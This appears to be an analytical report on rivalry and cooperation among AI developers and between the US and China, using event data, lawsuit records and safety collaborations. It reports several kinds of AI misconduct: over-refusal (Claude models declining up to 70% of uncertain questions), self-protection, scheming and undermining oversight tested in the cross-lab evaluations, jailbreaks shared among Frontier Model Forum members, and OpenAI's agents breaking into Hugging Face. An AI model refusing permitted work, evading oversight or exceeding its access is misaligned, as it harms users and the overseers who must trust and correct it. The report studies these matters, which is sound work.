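Two events from autumn 2026 have rough precedents among the events scored for 2024. The September agreement to create a channel for AI incidents resembles the defence chiefs' decision to resume military communications (+4.5), and the November rule on remote access to chips resembles the additions to the Entity List (−7.0).

The average is (4.5 − 7.0) / 2 = −1.25, which looks like a mildly unfriendly autumn in which little happened. In GDELT, an expression of disapproval scores −2, so a single official complaint would make a season look *more* hostile than a rule that restricts data centres around the world. Separate totals avoid this:

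| What happened | Average | Cooperation | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreement and one export rule | −1.25 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Two agreements and two export rules | −1.25 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| One official complaint | −2.00 | 0 | 2.0 |

Percentages can mislead in the same way. *Risk Analysis*, another page of Pang's database, has an index that adds the number of hostile acts to half the number of hostile statements, then divides by the number of all events. With 10 hostile acts, 20 hostile statements and 100 events, the index is 20%. If the two countries then held 100 extra meetings, the index would fall to 10%, even though the number of hostile acts and statements hadn't changed.

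Yuan, Song and colleagues (2020), in *The cooperative and conflictual interactions between the United States, Russia, and China*, measure cooperation and conflict separately, and do so for each country's actions toward the other. Direction matters because the two sides don't always behave alike. In the ICEWS data on the United States and China in *Relax, Tensors Are Here* (2015), friendly statements from the two sides tend to rise and fall together, but one side usually makes more of the hostile ones. The measure that Fan and colleagues use can't show such differences because it has only one score per pair of countries.

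Even with separate totals, the results depend heavily on how each event is coded. The countries agreed on the incident channel only in principle, so one coder might record an intention to cooperate (+4 in GDELT), another a consultation (as low as +1.9) and a third an act of diplomatic cooperation (as high as +8). The average for the autumn could then be anywhere from −2.55 to +0.50, even if the coders agreed about what happened.

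### Duplicates, language and secrecy

Counting news stories can mislead, as the most-reported events in GDELT show. Of the 20 US–China events with the most mentions, ten date from nine days in early 2020. The most-mentioned event is a "consultation" between Wuhan and Chicago on 30 January, with 8,932 mentions and a score of +2.8. The two cities almost certainly weren't holding talks. The software probably misread reports about coronavirus cases, which would explain why it rated the tone of the coverage as strongly negative. Five of the 20 events involve this pair of cities, all classed as cooperation, while none are from the 2025 trade war.

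GDELT may also record a meeting twice, once in each direction, but an export rule has only one direction. If it recorded the autumn 2026 meeting twice, the average would become (4.5 + 4.5 − 7.0) / 3 = +0.67, and a slightly hostile autumn would look slightly friendly. To limit such errors, researchers can merge records that share a date, a pair of actors and an action. They can also correct for the growth of the media, as the Political Relations Index in The China Story's *China and the Quad countries* does. Neither remedy would remove the talks between Wuhan and Chicago, because those records are wrong as well as duplicated.

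Language causes a subtler bias. The Tension index uses only American newspapers, and Zhu and colleagues took their daily news from a British one. English-language reporters may cover American rules in more detail than Chinese ones. Translating Chinese news helps only partly because, as Halterman and colleagues point out, machine translation often produces correct but unusual phrases that a dictionary is likely to miss. *Trade sentiment and the stock market* instead measures Chinese coverage directly, with an index of the tone of Chinese media that helped to explain share prices in 2018 and 2019. But the Chinese state controls much of that media, so a change in tone may reflect an instruction to editors.

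Secrecy probably makes technology relations look worse in event data than they are. A government has to publish an export rule, because companies can't obey a rule they haven't seen. But if American officials privately warned Beijing about a runaway AI agent, both sides might prefer to keep it quiet, and a channel for such warnings could work well for years without appearing in the data. Hostile acts, especially hacking, can be secret too, so secrecy can also make relations look better than they are.

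### Do the scores mean anything?

The Goldstein scale gives similar numbers to very different acts. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025), which uses the same method as Fan and colleagues, scores American military aid to Ukraine at −8.0 for relations between the United States and Russia. China's exercises around Taiwan have the same score in the list for 2024. An exchange of two prisoners scores +7.0, enough to offset the addition of 42 companies to the Entity List.

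Fan and colleagues had the language model adjust scores for context, which should help. The scores were also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.93 between two runs of the same model and 0.88 with other models. But models trained on similar text could produce similar scores that all exaggerate the importance of a prisoner exchange.

The result depends on the scale used. On a scale designed for China's foreign relations, which runs from −9 to +9, tighter limits on dual-use technology exports score −0.3 and setting up a political or security dialogue scores +0.6. The agreement therefore outweighs the export rule, and autumn 2026 comes out positive, whereas the rule counts for more on the Goldstein scale. Neither scale is obviously wrong, since the value of a dialogue depends on what comes of it.

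Schrodt recommends comparing several independent datasets and models, as hurricane forecasters do. If every dataset shows that conflict rose in 2018, the finding is fairly reliable. If their results for autumn 2026 differ, researchers should report the differences rather than choose one result.

### How far is reported conduct from enmity?

Event data measure reported conduct, while enmity, e, is a preference among outcomes. An export rule would score −7.0 whatever its motive. Coding also discards details that could help reveal that motive, such as the exemptions in the November rule.

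Measures of countries' conduct can easily be mistaken for measures of public attitudes. Zhu and colleagues built a simulation of how the American public feels about China and checked it against Tsinghua's scores, which they treated as the true record of American attitudes. But those scores measure relations between countries, and public opinion can move separately. In their data, 2025 had by far the most significant events, including a trade war, yet Americans became slightly friendlier towards China between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

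The order of events can suggest whether a state is retaliating. On 3 August 2026, the United States banned goods from 43 more Chinese companies over suspected forced labour, according to the *U.S.-China Relations Monthly Brief* (2026) from CGCC, a Chinese business group in America. China responded two days later by banning trade with seven American entities and tightening its controls on drone exports. If Chinese restrictions usually follow American ones within days, and rarely come without them, retaliation explains their timing better than a constant wish to do harm. But the timing could be the same whether a government retaliates out of anger or to deter the next restriction.

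Event data are more useful for testing a measure of enmity than for replacing one. If researchers could put a standard gamble to officials in both countries, they could check whether higher estimates of e came before more hostile acts. They would learn more if each record also included what the act cost the country responsible. A government that gives up billions of dollars in chip sales to slow a rival reveals how much it is willing to lose, though that willingness may reflect distrust as well as enmity.

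## How hostile are the heads of the leading AI companies to one another?

Researchers rarely see what officials say in private about a rival country. They see more of what the heads of AI companies say in private, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public hundreds of pages of emails, texts and notes. Some of the emails predate OpenAI, so the people who wrote them probably did not expect a jury to read them.

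### What did OpenAI's founders fear?

OpenAI began partly as an attempt to stop Google from building AGI first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles many of the founders' messages. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. In February 2016, Musk told two of his co-founders that DeepMind, the Google-owned lab led by Demis Hassabis, was causing him extreme stress. He thought DeepMind wanted one mind to rule the world, and wrote, "If they win, it will be really bad news."

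In September 2017, Musk's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote that they shared his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". But they had begun to fear the same of Musk. The founders were discussing how to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to be chief executive with a majority of the shares. He had proposed that his initial control would soon shrink to about a quarter of the votes on a larger board. Sutskever and Brockman objected because they did not trust him to give up control once AGI was close, whatever he intended at the time.

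The founders mainly feared that a rival would build an AI that did what he wanted and use it to become a dictator. That fear directly raises enmity (e), so the emails are the closest thing to documented enmity between developers. They also show some distrust of rivals' safety. Brockman mentioned that Musk had called other institutions' safety work a fig leaf.

The best clue to how high this enmity was is an email that Brockman sent Musk in January 2018. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he wrote, and he said OpenAI should adopt a "better red than dead" outlook. (The Cold War slogan meant that living under communism was better than dying in a nuclear war.) This outlook implies that e was below 1, but it could still be 0.9, in which case Brockman would have accepted a 90% risk of disaster to keep the rival from winning. He also wrote that OpenAI needed to *communicate* this outlook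 to keep the moral high ground, which he called its biggest tool, so even this private email may be partly about public relations.

The evidence also depends on which emails were published. OpenAI (2024) released many of them while defending itself against Musk. Its copy of Brockman's email omits a remark that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry group, to draw attention away from OpenAI. The compiled archive includes the remark.

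### What did Musk want from the courts?

Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued OpenAI in early 2024, then refiled the case in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). He had given OpenAI $38 million when it was a non-profit, and he accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of stealing a charity by adding a for-profit business.

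*Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from OpenAI, undo the company's restructuring, and make it pay more than $130 billion to its non-profit arm. He wasn't asking for the money himself, so wanting damages is a poor explanation for the suit. But losing its leaders just before it listed its shares could have crippled OpenAI, which would have helped xAI far more than a payment. OpenAI's lawyer called the case a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

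The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Altman testified that Musk's public attacks had been extremely painful because he had once respected Musk so much, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. On 18 May, nine jurors took about 90 minutes to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims.

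According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), the jury answered questions only about the time limits, so it never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested he would struggle because when time ran out was a question of fact. Appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact.

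The jury found that Musk knew of the conduct he complained about by 2021. He sued about three years later, when he had a competing company. The timing looks commercially motivated, and a simple grudge would probably have led him to sue sooner, since he had fallen out with the other founders in 2017. But sincere fear of what OpenAI would do with AGI would also fit the timing, because OpenAI became much more likely to win the race after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Musk says he understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023.

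OpenAI also says it offered Musk shares in its for-profit arm several times and he declined. His refusal suggests that he cared about more than money, though taking the shares would have made it harder for him to complain about the company later.

### Do lawsuits measure hostility?

xAI sued OpenAI as well. It accused OpenAI of luring away engineers to get at its source code and its methods for building data centres quickly, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's AI War With OpenAI Explained As Rift Intensifies*. OpenAI called the case harassment and replied that xAI was "hemorrhaging talent". On 15 June 2026, a judge dismissed the suit without letting xAI amend it again. xAI had failed to allege plausibly that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

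In another case, Musk's companies sued Apple and OpenAI over the deal that put ChatGPT on iPhones. They settled with Apple in September 2026 but continued against OpenAI. *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in October they were still urging the judge to leave the dispute to a jury. Their decision to settle only with Apple may reflect a grudge against OpenAI, or Apple may have offered something that OpenAI wouldn't. The settlement is secret, and TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI non vedrà l’accordo segreto tra X, SpaceXAI e Apple* reports that the judge read it and refused to let OpenAI see it.

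Business partners also fight each other in court. Apple has accused OpenAI of benefiting from stolen trade secrets, and in October 2026 OpenAI made a nearly identical allegation against Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders insult each other in public, had no lawsuit between them as of July 2026. A researcher who measured hostility by lawsuits would therefore conclude that OpenAI had a better relationship with Anthropic than with Apple.

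Companies can also hurt a rival by refusing to serve it. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs. Claude* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models in August 2025, after finding that OpenAI's engineers were using Anthropic's coding tools. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing products. Two months earlier, it had cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was rumoured to be buying. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would cut off Cursor, another coding tool, after Musk's SpaceX bought it.

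In the Windsurf and Cursor cases, a customer lost access when it joined a competitor or seemed about to. Windsurf's and Cursor's founders hadn't offended anyone, so commercial positioning explains this better than dislike. Anthropic also said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety tests, which a company trying to harm its rival would have little reason to do.

### How did OpenAI and Anthropic fall out?

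Dario Amodei led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. He left in late 2020 with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic the next year because they thought AI needed a more responsible steward. They gave up senior jobs at a leading lab for a company with no product, which suggests their concern about responsibility was sincere.

The rivalry has affected how fast the companies release their models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI officials had considered a March 2023 launch for a chatbot. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on one and told staff to get OpenAI's ready as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. Altman could have given that order without disliking Amodei, since learning that a rival is close is reason enough to hurry.

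Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 but held it back for safety research, then spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. An experience like that could make a company more willing to rush next time, even if its leaders felt no differently about their rival.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman and briefly talked to Amodei about merging the two companies under his leadership. The idea infuriated many OpenAI employees, and they stayed angry after Altman returned. In 2026 the disputes became more public:

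| Month | Dispute |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials mock the idea of adverts in chatbots, and Altman calls them deceptive |
| February | At a summit in India, Altman and Amodei refuse to join hands for a photograph with the prime minister and raise their fists instead |
| February and March | Anthropic loses its Pentagon business, and OpenAI signs its own deal within hours |
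| April | OpenAI's chief revenue officer tells staff that Anthropic's revenue figures are inflated |
| June | Anthropic files to list its shares, and OpenAI follows a week later |
| September | The companies dispute the credit for solving a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow |

The photograph is the most famous piece of this evidence but probably the least informative, because two people who refuse to hold hands can still prefer each other's success to a 1% risk of disaster.

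Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also led Amodei to criticise OpenAI. According to an article in Mint, Amodei refused to drop Anthropic's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government then stopped using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Altman appeared to support Anthropic's position in public while negotiating his own contract, which he said had similar limits. In a message to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's claims "mendacious" and accused it of "safety theater". After the message leaked, he apologised for its tone and said his thinking had changed.

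Amodei's message to staff is better evidence of what he felt than a television commercial, although he also had an interest in keeping his employees loyal. In it he mostly expresses distrust. He accused OpenAI of lying about its safeguards, which is a claim about its honesty that could be true or false. The passages published in the press don't show whether he would rather risk a disaster than see OpenAI succeed with proper safeguards.

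The dispute over Navier–Stokes had little to do with safety. Murgia reports in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that a New York mathematician and a collaborator at Anthropic were close to a solution when OpenAI claimed one, after spending millions of dollars and using about 10,000 AI agents. A proof is equally useful whoever finds it, so the quarrel suggests that much of the rivalry is the ordinary wish to come first.

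The race between OpenAI and Anthropic to list shares is mostly about money. The first to list can influence how investors value both, and the two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic reports everything customers pay, including the part that goes to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI subtracts Microsoft's share. In September, Altman said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to list in 2026, given the concerns about AI safety. A month earlier, his finance chief had been telling staff that the listing could come as early as 2027, so waiting past 2026 was probably not much of a sacrifice.

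### Would enemies do business with each other?

Anthropic is a major customer for computing capacity from Musk's data centres, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Musk has long disagreed publicly with Amodei, yet he is selling a rival the computing power it needs to build a better model. In principle, this suggests that his enmity has a limit.

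Suppose the sale earns Musk's company 1% of the value of winning the race and shifts five percentage points of the chance of winning from xAI to Anthropic. If both companies would build a safe system, Musk loses e% of that value for each point shifted, or 0.05e in total. He gains from the sale only if 0.05e is less than 0.01, which means e must be below 0.2.

Nobody outside the companies knows the real numbers, and the limit could disappear altogether in two cases. If Anthropic could rent the same capacity elsewhere, refusing to sell would lose Musk the money without slowing Anthropic down. If the sale raised Anthropic's chance of winning by lowering OpenAI's rather than xAI's, it would not hurt xAI's chances, and Musk might even have accepted a lower price if he particularly wanted Altman to lose.

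Google, which develops its own Gemini models, also profits from a competitor by taking a share of what some customers pay for Claude. Musk has also considered working with a critic. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears about AI hysterical, according to a journalist's email in the archive, but the trial revealed texts in which the two discussed buying OpenAI together.

In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Altman agreed, and Musk posted "Dario is right". People who couldn't bear each other might have stayed silent, although agreeing in public takes little effort. In an earlier interview, the investor Vinod Khosla said he was 80% sure Musk had once called for a slowdown to give himself time to catch up.

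### Dislike, fear or business?

Personal dislike, sincere fear of a dangerous winner and commercial positioning predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | Hostility follows a person, even when it costs money | The photograph in India; Musk settles with Apple but not with OpenAI | Musk does business with Amodei's company |
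| Fear | People worry in private, before much money is at stake, about what the rival would do | The emails of 2015 to 2017; Amodei's departure from OpenAI | Musk sells computing power to Anthropic |
| Business | Companies attack whoever threatens their revenue, especially around deals | The access disputes; the argument over revenue; the race to list shares | Musk turns down shares in OpenAI; Anthropic holds Claude back in 2022 |

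Fear explains the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic better than commercial competition or personal dislike does, because there was little revenue to fight over at the time. Commercial competition explains the timing of most disputes since 2025. Dislike may account for their tone, but it explains little of what the companies have done. The action most likely to have been driven by dislike is Musk's refusal to drop the iPhone lawsuit, but that also has a commercial explanation.

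Fear of a rival is hard to separate from business interest because both usually lead a company to do the same thing. A company that thinks its rival is dangerous has both a moral and a financial reason to win. Murgia argues that each company believes it should be the one to develop powerful AI because its rival is flawed. A former Anthropic researcher described the mood to her as hubris, along with "Fear that the next guy will do it even worse." People who stand to get rich by winning may find it easy to believe that their rivals would do worse, and they may believe it sincerely.

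The most informative cases are those where the two motives conflict. Anthropic put caution ahead of revenue when it held back Claude in 2022. In 2026 it weakened its pledge to withhold models that it couldn't make safe, citing pressure from competitors. That served its business, but a company would also do this if it thought a less careful rival would otherwise win. Musk's sale of computing power to Anthropic does separate the motives. If he feared Anthropic as much as he once feared DeepMind, he put business first.

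A change of leader would be another way to distinguish dislike, fear and commercial rivalry as causes of hostility. If Altman left OpenAI, dislike of him would stop mattering, fear would depend on who replaced him, and the commercial rivalry would continue. OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023 and discussed a merger with Anthropic, but he returned within days, too soon to show how his departure would affect the hostility.

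### How much do a leader's feelings matter?

The launch of ChatGPT shows that one person's order can bring a product's release forward by months. But leaders don't always get their way. Altman clashed with his finance chief over how quickly OpenAI could go public, and reportedly told her to find different bankers and lawyers if necessary. Within three months of the company's filing, he had postponed the listing. Boards can remove a chief executive, and staff can make a merger unattractive by objecting to it. Musk's feelings probably matter more than Altman's or Amodei's, since he has tried to keep personal control of his ventures and the 2017 emails show how much he cared about that control.

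Staff also move between the companies. The Indian Express' *How Anthropic leapfrogged arch rival OpenAI to a near-$1 trillion valuation* describes leading AI researchers as a strikingly small circle who trained under the same mentors and keep recruiting from one another's labs. This could reduce enmity, since researchers have friends at rival companies and may still own shares in a former employer, so they gain if it succeeds. It could also increase enmity when people leave because of what they learned about a company from the inside, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

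A rival's job offers can look like an attack. In December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's first employees huge offers "to try to kill it". He suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. DeepMind may have just wanted good researchers, but OpenAI's founders already expected hostility from it.

Employees who have worked at two rival companies would be good people to survey, because they know how carefully each one tests its models and should rely less on rumour than outsiders do. Researchers could put the standard gamble to them in an anonymous survey, and compare people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic with those who went the other way. If both groups would accept a substantial risk of disaster to stop their former employer from winning safely, the enmity between the companies would extend well beyond their chief executives.

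## What cooperation between competing AI developers can be observed?

The leading American AI companies cooperate on safety even while their leaders quarrel. They warn each other about threats, and in 2025 two of them tested each other's models. This suggests that each sees some benefit in its rivals' safety, but a company with high enmity can see that benefit too. At an enmity of 0.9, a team that expects its rival to win would still prefer the rival's system to be safe.

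### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit that doesn't lobby. Its members fund it through fees and have representatives on its board. Most of the board members listed in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) work on policy or responsible AI. The board members' willingness to work together may be a poor guide to the attitudes of the people who decide when to release a model.

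The Forum had operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the $3 million came entirely from equal fees, each member paid about $500,000. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or about 400 times as much per year, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). The fees don't include the time that the companies' own experts give to the Forum, but membership still costs little for companies of this size.

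In late 2023, the four founders and several philanthropists also set up a $12 million AI Safety Fund. Its first two rounds of grants totaled at least $9.2 million. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can solve practical problems in virus research.

The Forum also publishes guidance on testing models for dangerous abilities. In autumn 2026, it released *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and companies currently have no common way to rate how serious one is. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the framework scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four measures, including how much it adds to what attackers can already do. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic might score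 0 on that measure, because criminals can already buy that service.

Anyone can read and criticise these publications, but a company can help write a safety guide without sharing anything it wants to keep from its rivals.

### What do the members tell each other?

The members went further in March 2025. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all of them signed an agreement that covers three kinds of information:

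- **Vulnerabilities:** ways of getting round a model's safeguards or corrupting it, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including who might be responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety procedures. Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information. The update said the Forum's arrangements kept the exchanges confidential, protected intellectual property and complied with competition law.

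Outsiders can confirm that the agreement still exists, because the Forum's director told Congress in June that all six members were party to it (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). But outsiders can't tell how much the members share. The Forum hasn't announced how many warnings the companies have exchanged, who sent them, or any problem that a company fixed as a result. It has good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, but it could publish a yearly count of warnings without helping attackers.

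### Who is missing?

In June 2026, all six members were American, and Musk's xAI wasn't among them. The Forum's criteria don't mention nationality. A member must be able to build or deploy frontier models, which outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A Chinese company less than a year behind the leaders could therefore qualify on ability, though it would also need a record of safety and a willingness to contribute.

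Export control law is another obstacle. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies can share under it, which would matter much more if one of them was Chinese. He also warned that foreign rivals were copying American models, and it would be awkward for the Forum to admit companies that its members suspect of doing so.

xAI's absence is harder to interpret, because it isn't public whether the company applied. In February, the Forum said it planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, but it didn't name them.

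### What did OpenAI and Anthropic find in each other's models?

The best-documented cooperation between two developers is a cross-lab evaluation, in which one company tests a competitor's model with permission. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. On 27 August, Anthropic published its results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), and OpenAI published its own separately (OpenAI, 2025).

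Each company gave the other access to its already public models through an API, the interface that lets software send questions to a model. Both companies switched off some of the safeguards around their models for each other, such as filters that block dangerous answers. With those filters on, a tester can't easily tell whether the model itself would have refused.

| | Anthropic tests OpenAI | OpenAI tests Anthropic |
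|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Behaviour tested | Flattering users, whistleblowing, protecting itself, helping with misuse, undermining oversight | Obeying the right instructions, resisting jailbreaks, making up facts, scheming |
| Main criticism | All but o3 were too willing to help with misuse | The models refused up to 70% of questions when unsure, and resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 |

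Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for alignment and published the results. Neither company found the other's models to be seriously misaligned. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), the misuse covered in the tests included requests for detailed instructions on making drugs.

Both companies also published results unfavorable to their own models. Bowman and colleagues judged o3 to be at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's models. OpenAI's tests showed that o3 and o4-mini answered far more questions than Claude did but made up facts more often. *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the right balance between answering and declining was probably somewhere between the two companies' models.

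A company that only wanted to damage its rival would have left out the praise. But the companies also had fairly little to lose by accepting the criticism. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the reports came out, and it wrote in its own report that the new model was better in several of the areas tested. The other models were already on sale, so any customer could have found many of the same faults.

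Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude before the results of the exercise came out, but both companies still published them. Nicholas Carlini, one of Anthropic's testers, said he hoped such tests would become regular practice.

### Have they done it again?

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies came close to a second round of testing each other's models. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, says that the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in 2026. Each would have tested the other's commercial models through an API for weaknesses and possible dangers. The proposed agreement excluded unreleased models, and both companies promised not to keep the other's data.

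Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays an account that the companies reached the contract stage but then dropped the deal for unknown reasons. Neither appears to have published a second set of results since.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would adopt similar tests. There is no public sign that another pair of developers has done so. In a later project, Anthropic fellows worked with researchers from Thinking Machines Lab to compare how models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI handled more than 300,000 difficult scenarios. Nothing suggests that OpenAI, Google or xAI gave the researchers special access.

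The idea still has supporters. Musk suggested something similar in September 2026, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman called it "the smartest safety idea in months", but these statements don't commit either of them to opening a model to a competitor.

### What changed after the security incidents of 2026?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the companies began to talk more. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The talks seemed to be about safety measures, not slowing development. It isn't public whether OpenAI used the Forum's channel to warn the other members about the incident, and the voluntary agreement wouldn't have required a warning.

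The companies have given independent evaluators more access than they have given each other. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI agreed to give four organisations access to internal resources such as source code, training data and, in one case, models it hasn't released. Anthropic's testers had no such access in 2025. The difference needn't reflect hostility, because almost any company would hide its source code from a competitor.

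Evaluators could help the companies trust each other. METR, a non-profit research organisation, helped document OpenAI's incident and then began to investigate Anthropic's. If both companies trust METR, it can tell each of them, without passing on any secrets, whether the other's safeguards work. In the two-lab example from the first section, a credible report could raise a lab's trust in its rival above the 44% needed for the lab to be careful.

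However, the companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that one proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make it harder to compare the companies' current practices. According to two of Reuters' sources, OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish until early October. Such control would make the evaluators' reports less reassuring to a suspicious rival. Anthropic disputed that this account described all of its discussions.

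### A common opponent

The Forum's members have also worked together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models through distillation. *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary that cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing their methods of detecting distillation and telling each other about customers who broke their terms of service.

This work has a safety purpose. Meserole told Congress that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. If a company then releases the copy for anyone to download, criminals can use it with no safeguards to get past. But copying also lets competitors offer similar models more cheaply, so American companies would have a reason to fight it even if the copies were safe.

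Companies can cooperate against an outsider without trusting or liking each other. Suppose that sharing a detection method lowers a Chinese company's chance of winning the race by four percentage points and raises OpenAI's and Anthropic's by two each. Suppose also that all three would build a safe system, and that OpenAI's enmity is 0.5 towards the Chinese company and 0.9 towards Anthropic. OpenAI gains 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 because it is more likely to win. It loses 0.02 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.008 because Anthropic is now more likely to win instead of the Chinese company. OpenAI is slightly better off sharing the method, even though it would much rather lose to the Chinese company than to Anthropic.

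If the companies were to cooperate just as closely against an American start-up that copied a model and removed its safeguards, concern for safety or profit would explain their behaviour better than hostility to China.

### What limits cooperation besides enmity?

**Competition law.** Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a deal between competitors to limit output. On 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming paying subscribers.

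The law is much less of an obstacle to sharing warnings. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement in which the two federal competition agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The statement doesn't settle whether companies can coordinate the timing of their releases. In December 2024, the Biden administration withdrew the general guidance for companies on working with competitors. The agencies hadn't replaced it by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

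Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption from competition law, while Lehane said OpenAI didn't need one for its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His concern is reasonable, because companies that agree on safety rules could choose ones that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Cooperation between the leading companies might then reflect a wish to beat everyone else. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt only the sharing of information about certain serious threats, including loss of control and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

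Testing a rival's model can expose trade secrets. The testing company learns where the model fails, and could use the model's answers to train its own. To limit this risk, the 2026 draft excluded unreleased models and forbade either side to keep data. But a promise to delete data is hard to check, so the arrangement still requires some trust.

**Liability.** Suppose Anthropic warned OpenAI in writing that a model was dangerous, OpenAI released it anyway, and someone was hurt. The victim's lawyers could use the warning to show that OpenAI knew of the risk. Musk said the liability in such a case "would be enormous". Ehsan argues that this makes voluntary testing unstable, because a company that avoids testing also avoids creating such evidence. A law that required every developer to take part would remove that advantage.

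Any of these problems, or enmity, could have ended the 2026 deal. The first exercise went ahead despite all of them, but by 2026 the models could do more damage and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a written record of their faults had become riskier. Enmity would be a better explanation if a company refused to share something that was legal to share, revealed no secrets and created little liability, such as a warning about a jailbreak that works on every company's models.

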